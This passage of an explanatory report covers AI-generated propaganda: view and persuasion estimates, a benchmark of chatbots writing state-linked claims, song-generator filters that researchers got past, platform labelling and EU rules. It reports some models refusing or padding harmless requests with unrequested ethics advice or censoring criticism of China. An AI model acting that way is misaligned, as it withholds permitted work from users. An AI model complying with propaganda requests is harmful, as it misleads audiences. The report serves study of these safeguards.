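| Opinions moved, low effect | 37,000 | **Assumed:** 0.02 standard deviations |
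| Opinions moved, high effect | 205,000 | **Assumed:** 0.11 standard deviations |

An "opinion moved" here is one more person agreeing with a statement such as "the United States is losing the war" soon after watching. If the audience would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations raises agreement by 0.8 percentage points, and an effect of 0.11 raises it by 4.4. The high figure is the average for stories in field experiments, which is generous for short clips because those experiments included whole films and series. The low figure is a guess, and the true effect could be zero. The estimate is one changed opinion for every 400 to 2,200 views, without accounting for people who later change back.

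The step for openness may lower the estimate too much. Experiments already average their effects over all participants, including people nobody could have persuaded, so removing those people first may discount them twice. The step makes sense only if the films' audience had firmer views than typical experiment participants, which is likely but unmeasured. Without it, the range becomes 125,000 to 685,000.

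The number of people matters even more. The Canadian report also estimated that 200 million users had seen at least one film. With that figure and the same 30 percent, the estimate rises to between 480,000 and 2.6 million changed opinions, entirely above the range in the table.

If a third of the 205,000 were American, they would be roughly one in 4,000 US adults, too few to detect in an ordinary survey of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The flat polls during the war rule out a large shift in opinion but are compatible with every figure in the table.

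If AI let the group release twice as many films and the same people watched them all, views would double to 166 million. The audience would still be 15.6 million people, each with eight views instead of four. More opinions would change only if the fifth to eighth views added something to the first four.

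## Tests of generators, streaming services and labels

Developers of generators can limit the audience for AI propaganda by refusing requests to make it, and platforms can do so by removing it or labeling what they leave up. Researchers and journalists tested all three safeguards in 2026 and found gaps in each.

### Chatbots and state-backed claims

The most systematic test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), covers text. It measured how often 17 AI models from eight developers would write social media posts promoting claims from state-linked sources in Russia, China and Iran. Its software collects about a million articles and posts a week and extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. It drops those that a fact-checking model finds to be true and samples 50 of the rest. Each model then receives four differently worded requests for each claim, none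 of which mentions propaganda or the claim's origin.

Another AI model judges the answers, and it agreed with human raters about 92 percent of the time. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, but not if it refuses or waters the claim down. In July 2026, compliance ranged from 9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91 percent for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral. The plainest request produced the most compliance, so the high rates do not depend on tricking the models.

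Mistral's three models added invented details in more than 60 percent of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but never exaggerated the claim, and it removed most of the harmful content in about a third of its answers.

A model can score well by avoiding politics altogether. To check for this, Quelle and colleagues also requested posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented criticisms of China, such as its violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests. The table shows the percentage of requests that some of the models fulfilled.

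| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless facts | Criticisms of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Haiku's low figure for state-linked claims is partly due to general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless facts, and the judge counted this as watering them down. Two of the Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, seldom repeated criticism of China, which looks more like censorship than safety. Moonshot's content filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests on that subject.

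An operator needs only one model that complies, so the most compliant models matter more than the average. Mistral's models are free to download, and Icard and colleagues could not rule out that the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516 had used one. The benchmark used only English, so it probably understates compliance in other languages. It also did not test songs, images or video, and someone who writes their own lyrics does not need a chatbot.

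A perfect score would not be ideal either. The benchmark excludes claims that the fact-checking model rates as true, but it can include predictions and opinions that nobody can verify. For example, Russian campaigns promote the view that Ukraine cannot win, which many people sincerely hold. A model that refused to help Russian propagandists express this view would also refuse to help those people.

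### Song generators

Nobody appears to have published a comparable benchmark for music. ADL found that Suno refused openly violent or hateful requests but still produced songs that praised a mass murderer or joked about the Holocaust. ADL collected songs that extremists had already made and shared, so it saw mostly the filter's failures and could not tell how often the filter worked.

Terrecon, which compiled the catalogue of 981 pro-Russian songs, tested Suno, Udio, Google's Flow Music and the Singaporean service Mureka by requesting songs in Russian and English with pro-Russian messages, dehumanising language and calls to violence. According to Glavcom, the services rejected some requests, but the researchers were able to make songs like those in the catalogue and upload them to YouTube Music and SoundCloud. They concluded that moderation mostly reacted to individual banned words rather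 than the meaning of a request. Glavcom gives no refusal rates, so it is unclear from its report how often the filters fail or which service is strictest.

Ambiguous songs such as the ballad "A Soldier's Daughter" would still be hard to classify with a filter based on meaning, because the company would have to judge the user's purpose, which it usually cannot see.

Suno tightened its rules in August 2026, mainly in response to lawsuits from record companies. InternetUA's *Скандальна нейромережа Suno вводить жорсткі обмеження* (2026) reports that Suno banned imitations of famous singers, introduced inaudible watermarks and planned to work with distributors to stop mass uploads. The watermarks could help investigators identify the generator that made a song. Limits on mass uploads would hinder someone with hundreds of war songs, but not someone with a single hit. The ban on imitation covers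 the fake Beyoncé songs praising Burkina Faso's ruler, but also the Ukrainian parodies of Ani Lorak.

### What platforms removed and left up

Platforms often act only after someone else points out the material. Glavcom reports that YouTube added AI labels to several of the songs and removed one of the researchers' test songs after New York Times journalists asked about Terrecon's findings. By then the artillery song had been available for two years. Glavcom does not mention YouTube removing any of the propaganda songs already in circulation.

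TikTok removed most of the Operation Overload posts that ISD sampled, and Meta regularly takes down coordinated networks, but removal counts show little about how long the material stayed up. A topical clip probably gets most of its views in the first few days, so removing it a month later may achieve little. YouTube closed Explosive Media's channel in April 2026, after its Lego-style films had gained tens of millions of views across several platforms.

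Spotify's removals have mostly concerned spam. The company says it has taken down 75 million "spammy tracks", according to Houghton (2026), *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*. Spotify attributed the disappearance of the Dutch song against asylum centres to the song's rights holders, so that case is not evidence that Spotify enforced a rule against the song's message.

The existing rules fit some operations well. The YouTube channels that DFRLab investigated posted invented news and near-duplicate videos, so a platform could act against them for deception or spam without judging their politics. Openly political cartoons are harder to classify. Explosive Media, for example, posts obvious fiction under its own name, and a dozen or so films about the week's news hardly count as the bulk or repetitive posting that spam rules target.

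Hate speech rules would cover the film in which Netanyahu drinks blood, but such rules generally don't protect politicians from ridicule. A ban on violent content broad enough to cover a video of a Lego missile strike would also cover the White House's videos of real strikes.

YouTube said it closed the group's channel for breaking its rules on spam, deceptive practices and scams, which cover several different offences. The best argument for calling the films deceptive is that the group hid that it worked for the Iranian government, a fact YouTube could not establish by watching them.

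### Labels on music services

In August 2025, YouTube, Meta and TikTok were taking steps to label AI-generated content and Spotify was not, according to Michigan Public (2025). A year later, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity may be artificial. Since mid-September 2026, the badge has appeared on profiles, in search results and in playlists. Spotify also excludes these artists from its editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default.

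The rule is narrower than 24 Канал's description, which was that Spotify no longer recommends generated music. The badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made", according to a company statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). A real person who makes war songs with Suno and releases them under their own name would not get the badge, so Spotify could still recommend the songs. Spotify has a separate tool, AI Credits, for describing how a song was made.

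Artists can declare themselves AI personas, but Complete Music Update (2026) points out that they have a reason not to, because they would lose recommendations. Spotify also applies the badge itself, which should catch some of those who don't declare themselves.

In December 2026, The Guardian reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies. The study found that the same AI-generated songs, including some by the well-known AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, could have an AI label on one service and none on another. The table summarises how the services approach AI music and how they responded to the songs The Guardian asked about.

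| Service | Approach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Detects AI songs automatically and labels them | Said uploaders can disguise songs, and that an update would probably catch these |
| YouTube | Requires uploaders to disclose AI content | Added the missing labels |
| Apple Music | Relies on record labels and distributors for AI tags | Asked them to review the songs |
| Spotify | Badges AI personas that listeners might take for people | Had not labelled the flagged artists when the article appeared |
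| Tidal | Announced that it would remove fully AI-made songs from 9 December 2026 | Did not reply |

The study rated Deezer the most consistent service. Record companies compete with AI music, so they have an interest in showing that services handle it badly, but The Guardian checked specific songs and several services acknowledged the gaps. The study did not examine political songs. An anonymous propagandist has little reason to disclose anything to services that rely on uploaders' honesty. Deezer analyses the recording itself, so its method should work about as well on an obscure war ballad as on a hit.

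Common standards could make labels more consistent. Clubic's *Des labels IA bientôt sur Spotify, Apple Music et les plateformes* (2026) reports that the music industry bodies RIAA and IFPI proposed two shared labels, one for fully AI-generated songs and one for songs made with AI assistance. Neither label would show who had funded a song. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling political arguments as AI-written barely changed how persuasive they were, so more consistent labels might not weaken propaganda much.

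### The EU's disclosure duty

The EU AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid September* (2026). Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Developers must also mark their generators' output in a form that software can detect.

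The duty is lighter for work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Its makers must still disclose the AI content, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A satirist might, for example, disclose it in the closing credits instead of an on-screen banner.

Much cultural propaganda falls outside the main duty. A Lego film is probably not a deepfake, because it does not look authentic. A song with an invented singer also seems not to be one, because the voice does not belong to an existing person. A clone of Beyoncé's voice would count as a deepfake. So would the exiled critics in Shaman's pro-war video if it were used in the EU, though Shaman could argue that the video is satire. The rule exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which would cover many enthusiasts. It can apply to makers outside the EU whose work is used there, but European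 regulators have little power over a studio in Tehran.

### Satire, protest and censorship

One argument against tighter controls is that dissidents and satirists also use these tools, including the creator of the Russian anti-war project Fertoke and the Ukrainians who parodied Lorak. A ban like Tidal's applies equally to a dissident's song and an artillery anthem, and a filter on political messages would require a company to decide which politics are acceptable. Some Chinese models refuse to describe the Tiananmen protests, which shows how such filters can serve a government.

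Detection errors can also cause harm. A human musician whose recording a detector mistakes for AI-generated music could be dropped from recommendations or, on Tidal, from the catalogue. Critics of a repressive government may need anonymity, which makes them resemble the hidden operators that detection software searches for.

Governments already suppress AI songs they dislike. In October 2026, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had streaming services block an AI-generated hit by DJ Narodnii whose chorus consists of crude insults. According to Meduza's *Russia’s media regulator blocks viral AI-generated song ‘You’re My Scumbag’* (2026), the country's youth affairs agency had demanded restrictions a month earlier. The musician, who had made the song to mock AI music, received no warning. Yandex Music also removed five remixes. The Russian news site Vesti reported that a version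 with music covering the swear words was available a day later. Vitaly Milonov, a member of parliament, proposed common rules for posting songs on streaming services.

This was not a protest song, and its return without the swearing suggests that the authorities objected to the language. The case is therefore weak evidence that Russia is searching for AI-made dissent. It does show that officials can have a popular song removed without warning its author, and they could use the same power against Fertoke.

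One reply to the free-expression objection is to target hidden sponsorship instead of content. Under such a rule, a satirist with no sponsor would have nothing to disclose and could stay anonymous. Explosive Media could keep mocking Trump if it named its government customers. A contractor who ran 40 fake fan accounts would break the rule even if the song the accounts promoted was harmless. Meta's rule on coordinated networks already applies whatever they post, and EU rules have required political advertisements to name their sponsors since October 2025. The EU rules would mostly not cover a song that fans share for free.

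This approach is fairer to satirists but harder to enforce, because contracts and payments are rarely public. Governments can also abuse it. Russia's "foreign agent" law, for example, punishes many journalists and activists by making them label their work as coming from someone under foreign influence. Platforms could reduce that risk by requiring evidence of payment or control and allowing appeals. They would then have to leave most of Terrecon's 981 songs online, unless the songs broke another rule, because nobody has shown who paid for them.
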